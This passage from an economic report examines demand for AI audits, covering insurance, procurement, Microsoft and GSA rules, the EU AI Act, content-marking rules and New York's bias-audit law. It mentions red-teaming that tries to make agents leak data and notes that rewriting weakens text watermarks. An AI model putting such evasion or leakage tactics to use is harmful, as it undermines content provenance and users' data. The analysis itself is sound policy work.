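Exclusions also can't create demand among companies that don't notice them. In an interview for *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally said that most companies had not bought AI policies and that many had lost AI cover without realising it. Her company sells underwriters the evidence they need to price AI risk, so she gains if insurers and their customers take the gap seriously. A company that does notice an exclusion may give up its AI project instead of testing it. *The Insurance Industry's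 Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) raises this concern and proposes policies to strengthen the market for AI insurance.

### Insurers that sell AI cover

Some insurers now sell the AI cover that others are removing. CFC added explicit AI cover to its intellectual property policy in September 2026 (Recamara, 2026, *CFC adds affirmative AI cover to its IP policy*). In November, Cowbell launched a separate policy for small and medium-sized firms that use AI agents (Rosanes, 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*).

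AIUC goes further and makes its insurance depend on testing. Its auditors try to make an AI agent leak data, invent facts or act dangerously, and the results affect the price and availability of cover (Insurance Journal, 2025). The company compares this to car insurance, which costs less for a car with airbags and anti-lock brakes (Fortune, 2025). ElevenLabs has similar insurance for the AI voice agents it sells. Eligibility depends on safeguards that include red-teaming simulations before launch, according to AiNews.

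In the bank's case, a premium discount could leave both the bank and its insurer better off. The audit costs $40,000 and saves the insured bank $5,000, so the bank needs a discount of at least $35,000. The insurer covers $1.9 million of the loss, so halving the risk saves it $95,000 in expected claims, more than enough to cover the discount. But if a superficial audit cut the risk by only a tenth, the insurer would save $19,000 and lose money by giving the same discount. The insurer, like the bank, therefore has to be able to recognise a good audit.

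AIUC writes the standard, arranges the audit and offers the insurance itself. An auditor that has to pay the claims loses money when it misses a weakness, so it has a better reason to be thorough than one that only collects a fee. That incentive is much weaker if another insurer carries most of the risk.

Carrier Management (2025) describes a survey of 600 corporate insurance decision-makers in China, France, Germany, Japan, the UK and the United States. More than 90% were interested in cover for generative AI, and over two-thirds would pay premiums at least 10% higher to get it. An extra 10% on a $50,000 premium is $5,000, far less than the bank's audit costs. An insurer that required an audit would probably lose many of these customers to one that didn't.

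### What cyber insurance changed

Insurers dealt with hacking in much the same way about 20 years ago. Lyons recounts that they found ordinary policies were covering losses nobody had priced, so they excluded those losses and sold separate cyber policies. But Rosanes reported in August that companies could already buy separate cyber insurance when the Insurance Services Office wrote its cyber exclusions, while state-approved insurers were offering no replacement product for generative AI.

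Cyber insurers took a long time to improve their customers' security. At first they relied on yearly questionnaires in which companies described their own defences. More recently, according to Trout, they have started to scan customers' systems continuously and have agreed to require controls such as multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) and software that monitors computers for signs of attack. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* credits cyber insurance with improving security at many companies and recommends the same approach for AI.

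AI insurers may not do as much. Trout, who now works at AIUC but finished the research before joining, acknowledges that insurers have kept cyber cover profitable partly by using crude measures such as a company's size and industry. If they can make money that way with AI, they have little need to reward a customer for an audit. Some cyber insurers have also supplied lawyers who stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the policyholder, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whom Trout set out to answer, think liability insurers are unlikely to set prices that encourage AI companies to become safer.

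Cyber insurers also settled on controls that are much easier to check than an audit. An insurer can easily check whether a company uses multi-factor authentication, but no single setting protects a chatbot from prompt injection. AI insurers could still ask for an inventory of AI systems, strict limits on what each one may do, and automated attack tests that the company repeats whenever the model changes. Those requirements would bring more business to sellers of automated red teaming than to firms whose specialists spend three weeks on one chatbot.

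## How do purchasing habits decide what gets bought?

Large companies buy most easily from suppliers they already have. A new supplier has to get past a budget holder, a security review, a legal review and a trial, and any of these can stop the sale. This favours big security vendors that add AI features to products the company already owns, even when a small specialist would run better tests. But the reviews also create some demand for audits, because a company that sells AI to cautious customers may need an audit to close a sale.

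### One purchase, step by step

Suppose an engineer on the bank's security team reads about prompt injection and wants to hire a 12-person start-up to red-team the customer-service chatbot. For $40,000 a year, the start-up provides a cloud-based tool that attacks the chatbot automatically and staff who check the results.

The engineer can't approve that fee. The customer service department owns the chatbot and benefits from launching it, while the security chief would take much of the blame for a leak, so each can argue that the other should pay. Like nearly all the companies Pentera surveyed, the bank has no separate budget for AI security, so it would probably have to take the money from something else, such as its ordinary penetration tests, or wait for next year's budget.

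The purchasing department then asks the start-up for its accounts, proof of insurance and security certificates, and the security team sends a questionnaire about how the start-up protects data. These checks are reasonable because the tool's logs would contain working attacks on the bank's chatbot, along with any customer data those attacks extracted.

Microsoft's published rules for suppliers give an idea of what a start-up faces. Microsoft directs all software purchases through an intake process, according to its *Supplier Security and Privacy Assurance (SSPA) program*. The *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026) requires a newly enrolled supplier to complete its compliance tasks before any work begins. A supplier of cloud software also needs an ISO 27001 certificate or another one named in its contract. A tool that uses a language model to write attacks would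 probably count as an AI system under Microsoft's broad definition, so the company selling AI audits would need an independent assessment.

At the bank, lawyers negotiate who pays if the tests crash the chatbot or the start-up loses the logs. The bank may want the start-up to accept liability for $5 million, which a company with 12 employees can't credibly promise.

For the trial, the bank's engineers have to build a copy of the chatbot with dummy accounts and agree on what would count as success. Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, said in February 2026 that many companies try out AI products without defining success (TechTarget, *AI security worries stall enterprise production deployments*). Success is even harder to define for an audit, because the bank can't count the weaknesses the start-up missed unless it planted some itself.

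If the start-up gets the contract, it has to persuade the bank to renew a year later. By then the engineer who wanted the tool may have left, and a year without a successful attack can make the fee look wasted. One of the bank's existing vendors may also have added a red-teaming feature.

A purchase that needs several approvals can fail even if each approver is likely to agree. If six departments have to approve it, and each independently has an 85% chance of doing so, the purchase has a 38% chance of going through. Adding a feature to an existing contract might need only two approvals, which would give it a 72% chance.

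Delay also hurts small sellers. If a start-up spends $150,000 a month and a bank takes nine months to sign a $40,000 contract, the start-up spends $1.35 million while it waits. It can sell to other customers in the meantime, but many of them will be just as slow.

### Who is responsible for AI security

In many companies, no single person is responsible for securing AI. The *2026 Cloud Security Report* (2026) from Check Point, which sells a security platform, draws on a survey of 1,042 security and IT professionals conducted early that year by the research firm Cybersecurity Insiders. Asked who was primarily accountable for AI security, 44% named the security chief or security team, 40% a committee drawn from several departments and 36% the IT leadership. Only 14% of organisations had a dedicated leader for AI security. Respondents could pick several answers, and on average they named about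 1.6 "primary" owners.

Responsibility looks much clearer in *The State of AI Friction* (Steffen, 2026), which reports an April 2026 survey of 152 IT and security leaders. The research firm EMA prepared the report for Protegrity, which sells data protection software. When asked who approves the launch of AI systems, 47.4% of respondents named the chief information security officer and 35.5% named the chief information officer or chief technology officer.

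The two results differ partly because EMA recorded only one answer per person and partly because it asked about a narrower power. A security chief can often block a launch alone, but paying for a test, fixing any problems found and monitoring the system afterwards all involve other departments. So the person best placed to insist on an audit may not have the budget to buy one.

Many companies also have rules that they don't enforce. In Check Point's survey, 45% of organisations had documented AI security policies, but only 14% enforced and audited them. Of the organisations surveyed, 56% had no formal process for testing the security of generative AI applications or tested them only ad hoc, and 46% had no structured way to assess AI vendors. At 42%, employees bypassed AI security controls that slowed them down. If a bank requires a security test for every chatbot but lets chatbots go live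 without a test report, its customer service department has little reason to wait for one.

Check Point gives a margin of error of three percentage points, which covers only chance variation between samples. The respondents came from Cybersecurity Insiders' community of security professionals, and those frustrated with their employer may have been more willing to answer. Still, few people would have a reason to falsely say that their company has no testing process.

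### Why buyers prefer products from vendors they know

The consulting firm BCG and the expert network GLG surveyed 302 security chiefs in March 2026. According to BCG's *Cybersecurity Budgets Are Growing Fast. AI Threats Are Growing Faster* (2026), 63% got AI tools from established platform vendors such as Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike and Microsoft, and only 29% from security start-ups. While 64% used the companies that develop leading AI models, they did so mainly to complement their security products rather than replace them.

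Most of the security chiefs had already reduced the number of vendors in 18 of the 24 product categories that BCG tracks. BCG thinks the leading specialist in a category may still win contracts, but mid-sized vendors are in danger because they may not be different enough to justify a separate contract. In Check Point's survey, 37% of respondents said their main plan for AI security spending was to consolidate around existing platform vendors, while 20% planned to buy the best specialised tools. Check Point recommends consolidation and sells the kind of platform that benefits from it, but BCG, which has no platform to sell, found the same preference.

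BCG's figures are better evidence of general buying habits than of demand for AI audits. The security start-ups it cites, Darktrace and Abnormal AI, mostly use AI to defend ordinary systems. Only 70 people answered its question about controls for AI systems, and fewer than a fifth of them had software to detect prompt injection.

Buyers have good reasons to use fewer vendors. Each one takes staff time to review, adds another screen for the security team to watch and is another company that could leak the buyer's data. BCG found that organisations with more advanced security consolidate vendors mainly to reduce complexity, while less advanced ones do it mainly to save money.

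Suppose the bank can buy from the start-up or buy a cheaper red-teaming feature from a vendor it already uses. The bank bears the full expected loss of $200,000 a year from the earlier example.

| | Specialist start-up | Feature from an existing vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly fee | $40,000 | $10,000 |
| One-off cost of reviewing and connecting the vendor | $35,000 | None |
| Reduction in expected loss | 60% | 30% |
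| Net benefit in the first year | $45,000 | $50,000 |
| Net benefit over three years | $205,000 | $150,000 |

If the bank looks only at this year's budget, the existing vendor is the better choice. Over three years, the specialist is better by $55,000. But if customers bear three quarters of the loss, the specialist saves the bank only $30,000 a year for its $40,000 fee, and the existing vendor is better over any period.

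In practice the bank can't be sure how much either test would reduce its expected loss, but it knows the specialist costs $75,000 in the first year and the existing vendor $10,000. A buyer who sees only those prices will choose the existing vendor even when the specialist's tests are far better.

A vendor that builds one testing feature for thousands of customers will probably concentrate on attacks that work against most chatbots. A specialist has more reason to try attacks that matter to a particular customer, such as getting a bank's chatbot to promise a mortgage rate. Bundling can create a conflict of interest, because a vendor that sells the bank both blocking software and red teaming could expose flaws in its own product by testing thoroughly. Attackers can also buy a popular testing tool and practise until they find an attack it misses.

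A mediocre test can still prevent more harm than an excellent one if many more companies use it. If 1,000 similar banks turned on the feature and 100 hired the specialist, the feature would prevent five times as much loss in total. Some platform vendors get their features by buying specialist start-ups, so a customer may end up with a start-up's technology without having approved the start-up.

### British defence and security organisations

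Public bodies have many of the same problems, and secrecy makes some of them worse. Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026), in *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, studied the armed forces, intelligence agencies and police for the Alan Turing Institute, with support from Imperial College London. Between August and October 2025 they reviewed government guidance and public information about the market, and interviewed government representatives and companies in 15 sessions. This let them identify obstacles and how they work, but not measure how common each one is. The companies they interviewed also stand to gain if the government buys more assurance.

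These organisations have strong reasons to test AI. Mistakes can kill people or cause miscarriages of justice, and commanders want to know whether a system can do what its seller claims. Interviewees said the Ministry of Defence's policy on dependable AI was a useful starting point for discussing assurance, but they wanted more detail. Those who hired outside testers did so mainly because they lacked the staff or money to test AI themselves, or because they wanted an independent opinion. Some also thought outside testing would be cheaper than building their own facilities.

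Intelligence agencies do most of their assurance in-house. They adopted AI early, when there were few outside firms to hire, and they had the skills to build their own processes. Now that they have those processes, they use outside tools only for some specialised tests. One interviewee called existing internal processes "free resources". Nobody has to approve a new contract to use them, but they take up staff time that could go to other work.

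Defence procurement is slow because it evolved for equipment that lasts for decades. An interviewee warned that if the military bought AI models the way it buys tanks, it would get "one model a decade". Much of the funding for autonomous systems in British defence won't arrive until 2027, so defence organisations can't yet show assurance companies that there will be steady work. Suppliers hesitate to develop a service for a pilot project that may never lead to a larger contract.

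Secrecy makes it hard for buyers to describe what they need. An assurance company may not be allowed to see the data or learn what the system is for, and some work requires staff with security clearances or companies approved to hold classified material. Police forces can't describe sensitive operations to the whole market, so they tend to go back to the few companies that have already passed vetting. One interviewee called this approach "ad-hoc". It gets the work done quickly, but a better tester outside that group may never hear about the job.

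Buyers are also confused about what assurance companies sell. Some interviewees used "assurance" to mean narrow technical testing, while others meant setting up compliance processes or something broader. Procurement staff may not know what evidence they can ask a supplier for, and some officials assume that anything the government has bought has already passed an assessment. Without certified assurance companies to choose from, organisations often adapt their own processes instead.

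Outside testing does happen where the task is clear. The police commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test live facial recognition for accuracy and bias, and the laboratory subcontracted a private company. Accuracy and bias are fairly easy to specify and measure. A contract to find every way someone could manipulate an AI agent is much harder to write.

One interviewee proposed that the government set the criteria, contractors test their systems against them, and the government check the results with its own staff or an outside firm. Karner and colleagues also suggest trying outside assurance companies on low-risk systems first, which would let a company build a track record before it asked for access to anything secret. They also suggest a central office that could tell organisations what assurance they need and who offers it.

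### How slow security reviews create demand

The reviews that keep out small security companies also delay AI projects. In the EMA survey, 82.9% of leaders agreed that security or compliance reviews had delayed moving AI projects into production. Among the 126 whose projects had been late, two-thirds reported delays of at least a month, and 29% reported delays of at least four months.

Steffen asked respondents to agree or disagree with a statement, which tends to produce more agreement than a neutral question. The survey also has no comparison with ordinary software, which also goes through security reviews. Protegrity benefits from the conclusion that companies should build data protection into their AI systems instead of relying on reviews at the end. Still, other sellers describe the same delays. In a survey by Apono, which sells access-control software, 98% of respondents said security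 and data concerns had slowed AI agent projects, added review steps or narrowed their scope, according to 24x7's *Cybersecurity Concerns Slow AI Agent Adoption, Report Finds*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted at the same event as Garman that he had been naive about how long large companies would take to evaluate AI tools.

These delays give companies that sell AI systems a reason to buy audits. Suppose a provider charges $10,000 a month for a chatbot, and an audit report shortens each customer's security review by two months. Each customer then starts paying two months earlier, which brings in an extra $20,000. A $40,000 audit pays for itself after two sales and brings in $200,000 after ten. When the bank audits its own chatbot, it can use the report for only one launch.

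The provider gains this money only if customers accept the report in place of some of their own checks. If every bank still sends its full questionnaire, the audit just adds to the provider's costs. In the EMA survey, 47.4% of leaders said the benefit they most wanted from better AI data security was lower spending on manual audits and compliance work, which was the most common answer. They would probably welcome an audit only if it replaced existing questionnaires.

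Companies can also get a project through review without buying any tests by removing the feature that worries the reviewers. In the EMA survey, 42.8% of respondents said they frequently did this with AI agents on high-value projects. The bank could stop its chatbot from sending emails, which would prevent an attacker from using it to email out customer data. The bank would avoid paying for an audit, but customers would lose a useful service.

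### Customers that require an assessment

A large customer can go further and refuse to buy from an AI supplier that has no independent assessment, as Microsoft does. Since March 2026, its program guide has required independent assurance from all suppliers of AI systems, whether they develop the systems or deploy someone else's. A supplier can hire an assessor to check it against the AI section of Microsoft's data protection requirements, or submit an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The supplier pays and must renew its compliance every year. Microsoft's purchasing software checks that the supplier has "green" status before a deal can go ahead.

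Such a rule deals with several obstacles to buying an audit. The supplier knows exactly what it needs, has a deadline and will lose a customer if it does nothing. Its sales department now has a reason to support the purchase, which it may never have had when the only argument for it was the risk of a leak.

But the rule creates demand for one kind of assessment and much less for red teaming. Microsoft's supplier requirements already had an AI section and defined red teaming in 2024 (Microsoft, 2024). Version 11 required suppliers to red-team AI systems and address vulnerabilities before deployment. Version 12 dropped that requirement in March 2026, according to *Microsoft DPR v12* (2026) by Schellman, a firm that carries out these assessments. A second assessor confirms the change in *Microsoft DPR Version 12 Updates* (Sefchick, 2026) and interprets it as a move from a single test towards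 responsibility for a system throughout its life.

Suppliers still have to assess risks, monitor their systems and prepare for incidents, and some will choose to red-team as part of that work. But a supplier that wants to spend as little as possible can now pass without paying anyone to attack its system. In the same update, Microsoft widened the market for independent assessment and removed the requirement most likely to bring work to specialised AI security testers.

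The assessor confirms compliance in a letter, which Microsoft accepts only if it contains no reservations, so suppliers have to fix every failure the assessor finds before they submit the letter. This is a good way to get problems fixed, but the letter, like any clean report, doesn't show how careful the assessor was. Schellman notes that Version 12 also removed the rule that suppliers had to use one of Microsoft's preferred assessors for the AI section. That gives suppliers more choice and may lower prices, but it makes it easier to find a lenient assessor.

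Governments can use their buying power in a similar way. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for federal agencies, published a draft contract clause on language models in March 2026 and revised it substantially after industry objected, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Robles (2026) reports in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* that the final version took effect on 19 October with further changes industry groups had asked for.

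A new model version can make an audit out of date. The clause addresses this by combining notice of a model change with access to the new model and tests that the buyer runs (Zava, 2026, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*). The bank would benefit from similar terms, because with notice alone it would know when its old audit expires but wouldn't have time to do another. Zava recommends that private companies copy this structure but warns them not to assume they have GSA's bargaining power. For example, a recruitment firm with 50 employees is unlikely to get a large AI provider to change its standard contract.

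A right to test creates demand for auditors only if buyers use it and lack the staff to run the tests themselves. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), GSA issued the testing clause as a temporary departure from its normal rules, ahead of formal rulemaking. The clause has been in force for less than seven weeks, so it is too early to tell whether agencies will run the tests or pay someone else to run them.

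## What happens to demand when a rule is postponed, and when it takes effect?

When lawmakers postpone a rule, companies have good reason to delay buying products that help them comply, even if they expect the rule to survive. Once a rule takes effect, companies mostly buy what somebody will check. Most of the best-known AI developers have signed a European code on marking AI-generated content. But few employers published the audits that New York City requires for automated hiring tools, and the city rarely noticed problems with them.

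### Why waiting can be rational

Suppose a company makes CV-sorting software, and a proposed rule would require detailed risk documentation. A compliance product that produces the documentation costs $100,000. The product is worth $240,000 to the company in avoided fines and retained customers if the rule survives, and nothing if lawmakers drop the rule. The company thinks each outcome is equally likely.

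If it buys now, it gains on average

½ × $240,000 − $100,000 = $20,000.

If it waits until lawmakers decide, it buys only when the rule survives, and gains on average

½ × ($240,000 − $100,000) = $70,000.

Buying now is profitable, but waiting is better by $50,000 on average, because there is a 50% chance that it saves the company from spending $100,000 on something useless. The company should wait unless it expects to lose more than $50,000 in the meantime.

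More generally, let *p* be the probability that the rule survives, *C* the price of the product, *V* its value under the rule and *D* the expected loss from waiting. Buying now yields *pV* − *C* and waiting yields *p*(*V* − *C*) − *D*, so waiting is better when

*D* < (1 − *p*) × *C*.

*V* doesn't affect when the company should buy, as long as it is larger than *C*. Convincing the company that the product is worth $400,000 instead of $240,000 therefore gives it no reason to buy sooner. Convincing it that the rule has a 90% chance of surviving works much better, because the company should then wait only if waiting costs less than $10,000. The seller could also promise to refund half the price if lawmakers drop the rule, which would halve the advantage of waiting.

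Uncertainty about a rule matters less for products that are useful without it. If the $100,000 product would still save the company $60,000 by preventing mistakes, the company could waste at most $40,000, and waiting is better only if the delay costs less than $20,000. A security test that finds real weaknesses is closer to this case than software that fills in a regulator's forms.

Waiting can also create a shortage of auditors if everyone does it. Suppose 1,000 companies need an audit by the same date and auditors can complete 100 a month. If they all wait until six months before the deadline, 400 will miss it, and the auditors can raise their prices. But each company has little reason to start early if it expects another postponement.

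### Europe's high-risk rules

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest duties for "high-risk" uses, which could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software, credit scoring, exam scoring and AI used in robot-assisted surgery as high-risk. A bank's credit-scoring system would be covered, but its customer-service chatbot normally wouldn't be. Providers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, keep technical documentation and make the systems accurate and secure.

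These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. In 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2027 through a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, it postponed them from August 2027 to August 2028.

A company that is certain the duties will arrive still has reasons to wait. Tests it pays for in the summer of 2026 may cover an outdated version of its software by December 2027, and it can use the 16 months to see which technical standards regulators accept. A postponement may also make the company less certain. If its estimate of the chance that the duties will apply as written falls from 90% to 50%, the expected saving from waiting to buy a $100,000 product rises from $10,000 to $50,000.

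There is little direct evidence of how many purchases companies deferred. Partnership on AI's study of demand found that buyers were waiting, which fits the theory, but the study doesn't separate the effect of the European delay from that of uncertainty elsewhere.

In August, Gartner still expected worldwide spending on products that secure AI to grow by 83% in 2026. However, most of those products stop attacks or control how employees use AI, and companies want them whether or not the EU postpones its rules. Sales figures from a company that sells the same compliance software in Europe and the United States would be better evidence of the postponement's effect. If the postponement reduced demand, the company's European sales should have slowed while its American sales didn't.

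The postponement probably hurts small sellers the most. The start-up from the earlier example, which spends $150,000 a month, would need $2.4 million to survive 16 months without the sales it had planned on. If several such companies close or move to other products, buyers will have fewer suppliers to choose from when they need one.

Demand for third-party audits also may not rise much in December 2027. As originally adopted, the Act lets providers of most high-risk systems outside regulated products, including recruitment and credit-scoring software, assess their own compliance. They will need documentation and tests, but many can do the work themselves.

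### Marking AI-generated content

The EU kept a much tighter timetable for its duty to mark AI-generated content. Providers have had to mark the output of new systems in a machine-readable way since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December. Deployers must label deepfakes and AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, with some exceptions.

Six independent experts wrote a voluntary code on how companies could comply, in consultation with more than 187 participants, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The code came out on 10 June 2026, less than eight weeks before the duty began, and has one section for providers and another for deployers. It adds no duties to the Act, and companies that don't sign still have to obey the law. Signing makes it simpler to demonstrate compliance,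 because regulators will focus on whether signatories keep to the code.

About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July, and 266 by 18 November, according to the European Commission. More than twice as many signed in the seven weeks before the duty began as in the following three and a half months. The deadline seems to have mattered, though the keenest organisations would probably have signed early anyway.

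Of the 266 signatories, 103 signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, so 56 must have signed both. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The deployers include Lufthansa, the energy company Iberdrola and the National Bank of Romania. About half of the signatories in July were small and new companies.

The total number of signatories is a poor measure of purchases. To sign, a company submits a form with a senior executive's approval, and it can do this before it has bought or built anything. The list also counts some groups many times. For example, 14 of the deployers' entries are from local offices of the advertising and media agencies McCann and Universal Media. The providers' signatures matter more because a handful of companies produce a large share of AI-generated content.

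The European duty covers text as well as images, video and audio. Text is the hardest to mark because it has no pixels to alter. Anthropic has introduced a watermark for text. In a common design for text watermarks, a secret key splits the vocabulary into two halves, differently for each word, and the model slightly favours one half. Readers don't notice, but software with the key can count how many words come from the favoured halves.

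Ordinary text would contain about 50% favoured words. Suppose watermarked text contains 60%. In a passage of 100 words, ordinary text reaches 60% by chance about 3% of the time, so a match is weak evidence of a watermark. In a passage of 1,000 words, ordinary text would reach 60% less than once in a billion times. The watermark is therefore much more useful for a long report than for a short social media post. Someone can also weaken it by rewriting the text.

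This count requires the key. A newspaper that wants to check a suspicious press release for such a watermark must therefore ask the AI provider, or a company the provider trusts with the key.

It is too early to know how strictly regulators will enforce the duty, since the grace period for older systems ended only this week. Providers with older systems faced no legal penalty for waiting until late November, so some may have bought marking tools in the last few weeks.

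### Free detectors and who pays for them

The European code generally has providers offer detection free of charge, and California's AI Transparency Act also requires them to give users a free detection tool. AI providers therefore have to pay to build or buy a tool, whereas publishers and the public might otherwise have paid detector companies to recognise the marks on AI-generated content.

California passed the act in 2024, and it took effect on 2 August 2026. It applies to images, video and audio, but not text. It requires a hidden mark, called a latent disclosure, that gives the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. Users must be able to check whether the provider's system created or altered a file by uploading it or giving a link.

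The law changed within two months. Senate Bill 1000 had already passed the state Senate by 33 votes to 1 when a committee of the other chamber analysed it in June, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026). It became law on 30 September and took effect at once, according to CalMatters (2026). Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains the main changes:

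| | From 2 August 2026 | From 30 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Providers covered | More than 1 million monthly visitors or users | No minimum |
| Free tool | "AI detection tool" | "Disclosure verification tool", which a third party may supply |
| Visible label | Provider must offer users the option | No such requirement |
| Hidden mark | Required where technically feasible | Still required, and must also say whether AI created or altered the content |

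The amendment caused problems both for companies that had waited and for companies that had acted early. A provider with 200,000 users had no duty under the act in August, when Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) warned that the pending bill could greatly expand the act's scope. On 30 September the act began to cover that provider, with no grace period. A larger provider that had built the option of a visible label for the August deadline had spent money on a feature the law no longer required.

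The value-of-waiting calculation assumes that a company has time to buy after lawmakers decide, which the small provider didn't. But the 33–1 vote in one chamber was a strong warning, because a bill that passes by that margin has a good chance of becoming law. The sensible course in August would have been to choose a supplier and agree on a price, but not to pay until the governor signed.

Removing the size threshold should create customers for third-party tools. Suppose 100 small providers each need a verification tool, and building and running one costs $200,000 a year. A specialist that could serve all of them for $2 million a year could charge each provider $30,000 and make a profit of $1 million. The tool has to work with each provider's marks, and users have to be able to find it easily from within the provider's system.

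Other parts of the law keep this market small. A tool only has to recognise the marks of the provider that offers it, so reading a signed record or a known watermark may be enough. The law creates no comparable demand for software that estimates from the content alone whether AI made it. Providers also don't have to monitor how licensees use their systems. They must act when they know that a licensee has disabled the marks, but the law doesn't require them to buy software that looks for such cases.

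AI providers also have different priorities from the people who use their detectors. A newspaper's picture desk wants a detector that still works after a picture has been cropped and screenshotted. The provider wants one that satisfies the law at the lowest cost, and a better detector may only make it easier to blame the provider's system for a fake. The act requires marks that are permanent or extremely difficult to remove, and it requires providers to use relevant feedback when they improve their tools. But picture desks don't pay for the detector, so they can't press for a better one by threatening to spend their money elsewhere.

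Detector companies can still sell things that the free tools don't provide. A picture desk won't want to upload each photograph to 50 websites. Because the law requires the free tools to support access from other software, a company could check a photograph with all of them at once and charge for the convenience, although providers may limit access to prevent misuse. Detectors that estimate whether content is AI-generated will also have customers as long as forgers use systems that leave no mark.

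More buyers are due to join the market. According to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*, 2025 amendments add duties for large online platforms and websites that host AI models starting 1 January 2027, and for makers of cameras and recording devices starting 1 January 2028. Camera makers have so far adopted C2PA voluntarily.

### New York City's bias-audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best test of whether a mandate creates demand for audits, because researchers have more than two years of evidence about it. The law applies to employers that use automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote. Each year, they must have an independent auditor check the tool for racial and sex bias. They must then publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tool. The city passed the law in late 2021 and postponed it twice before it took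 effect in July 2023.

Five months after the law took effect, 155 students looked at the websites of 391 employers as if they were applying for jobs (*Null Compliance*, 2024). They found published audits from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3%).

The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some probably didn't use such tools, and some may have published an audit where the students couldn't find it. Employers also largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them. It applies if a tool's score is the only factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor or overrules a human's conclusion. Two employers could use the same software and only one would need an audit, because the other's recruiters say they give more weight to interviews.

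The study calls this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer should have published one. Job applicants can't tell either, which is a serious weakness in a system that relied on complaints. The researchers knew of no complaints when the study came out.

Publishing an audit can also be riskier than not publishing it. The city's fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, for a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year, according to the study. But an audit that shows bias could help rejected applicants or a federal agency bring a discrimination case, which could cost far more, and the city's law doesn't protect employers from that. Employers therefore have a strong reason to keep a bad result private, or not to do an audit at all.

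This may be one reason the published results look so good. The law's measure of bias is the impact ratio. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. As a rule of thumb, American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, though the city's law doesn't set a minimum. Across the 13 distinct audits in the study, 96% of the ratios were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse ratios may also have chosen not to publish them.

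### What later reviews found

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over more than a year searching for every audit published under the law (*Auditing the Audits*, 2025). By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had a published audit, although more than 98% use applicant-tracking software, which often includes automated screening. The city kept no public register, and some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address.

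The audits they found were also weak. Many left out applicants whose race or sex the employer didn't know. For example, suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.84. If it also rejected 20 women who didn't state their sex, it actually selected 42 of 120 women, and the ratio falls to 0.70. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data of this kind could often bring a tool's ratio below 0.8. Some audits also used test data instead of data on the employer's own applicants, and it was often unclear how auditors had combined the figures.

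Combining figures across jobs can completely hide discrimination. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study that found hiring tools could pass bias audits and still discriminate. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for engineering jobs, and the same numbers apply for office jobs. A tool selects 60 men and 30 women for engineering, and 30 men and 60 women for office jobs. It selects 90 men and 90 women overall, so the ratio of women's to men's selection rates is 1.0, which shows no disparity.

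In December 2025 the comptroller, New York State's auditor, judged the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings, which cover the law's first two years. When state auditors called the city's hotline about hiring tools, operators sent 75% of the calls to the wrong place. The city had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same documents.

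With enforcement like this, an employer that cared only about fines would ignore the law to save money. Suppose an audit costs $20,000 and the city reviews one employer in 20 each year. If the city notices one problem in 17, an employer without a valid audit has about a 0.3% chance of a fine. Even at the maximum of $547,500, the expected fine is about $1,600, far less than the audit costs.

Employers may soon have more reason to buy audits. The city agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the city's enforcement agency has more money and staff, a new research division and a commissioner known for aggressive enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission. If the agency reviewed one employer in five and spotted every missing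 audit, an average fine of $100,000 would justify buying a $20,000 audit.

Both law firms advise companies to begin by listing their automated hiring tools. This makes sense even for an employer that expects weak enforcement, because a list costs little and has other uses. DLA Piper also suggests having outside lawyers review existing audits under legal privilege, which helps keep the findings out of court. Lawyers may therefore get work from stricter enforcement before auditors do.

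### State laws on AI developers

American states have since passed several laws aimed at AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most capable models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act will do much the same for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require yearly independent audits of such developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

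California also passed three laws on independent assessment in September 2026. Two of them, SB 813 and AB 1405, set up a system for assessors. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) covers all three laws, and CIO Dive describes those two.

| Law | Main requirement | Date |
|---|---|---|
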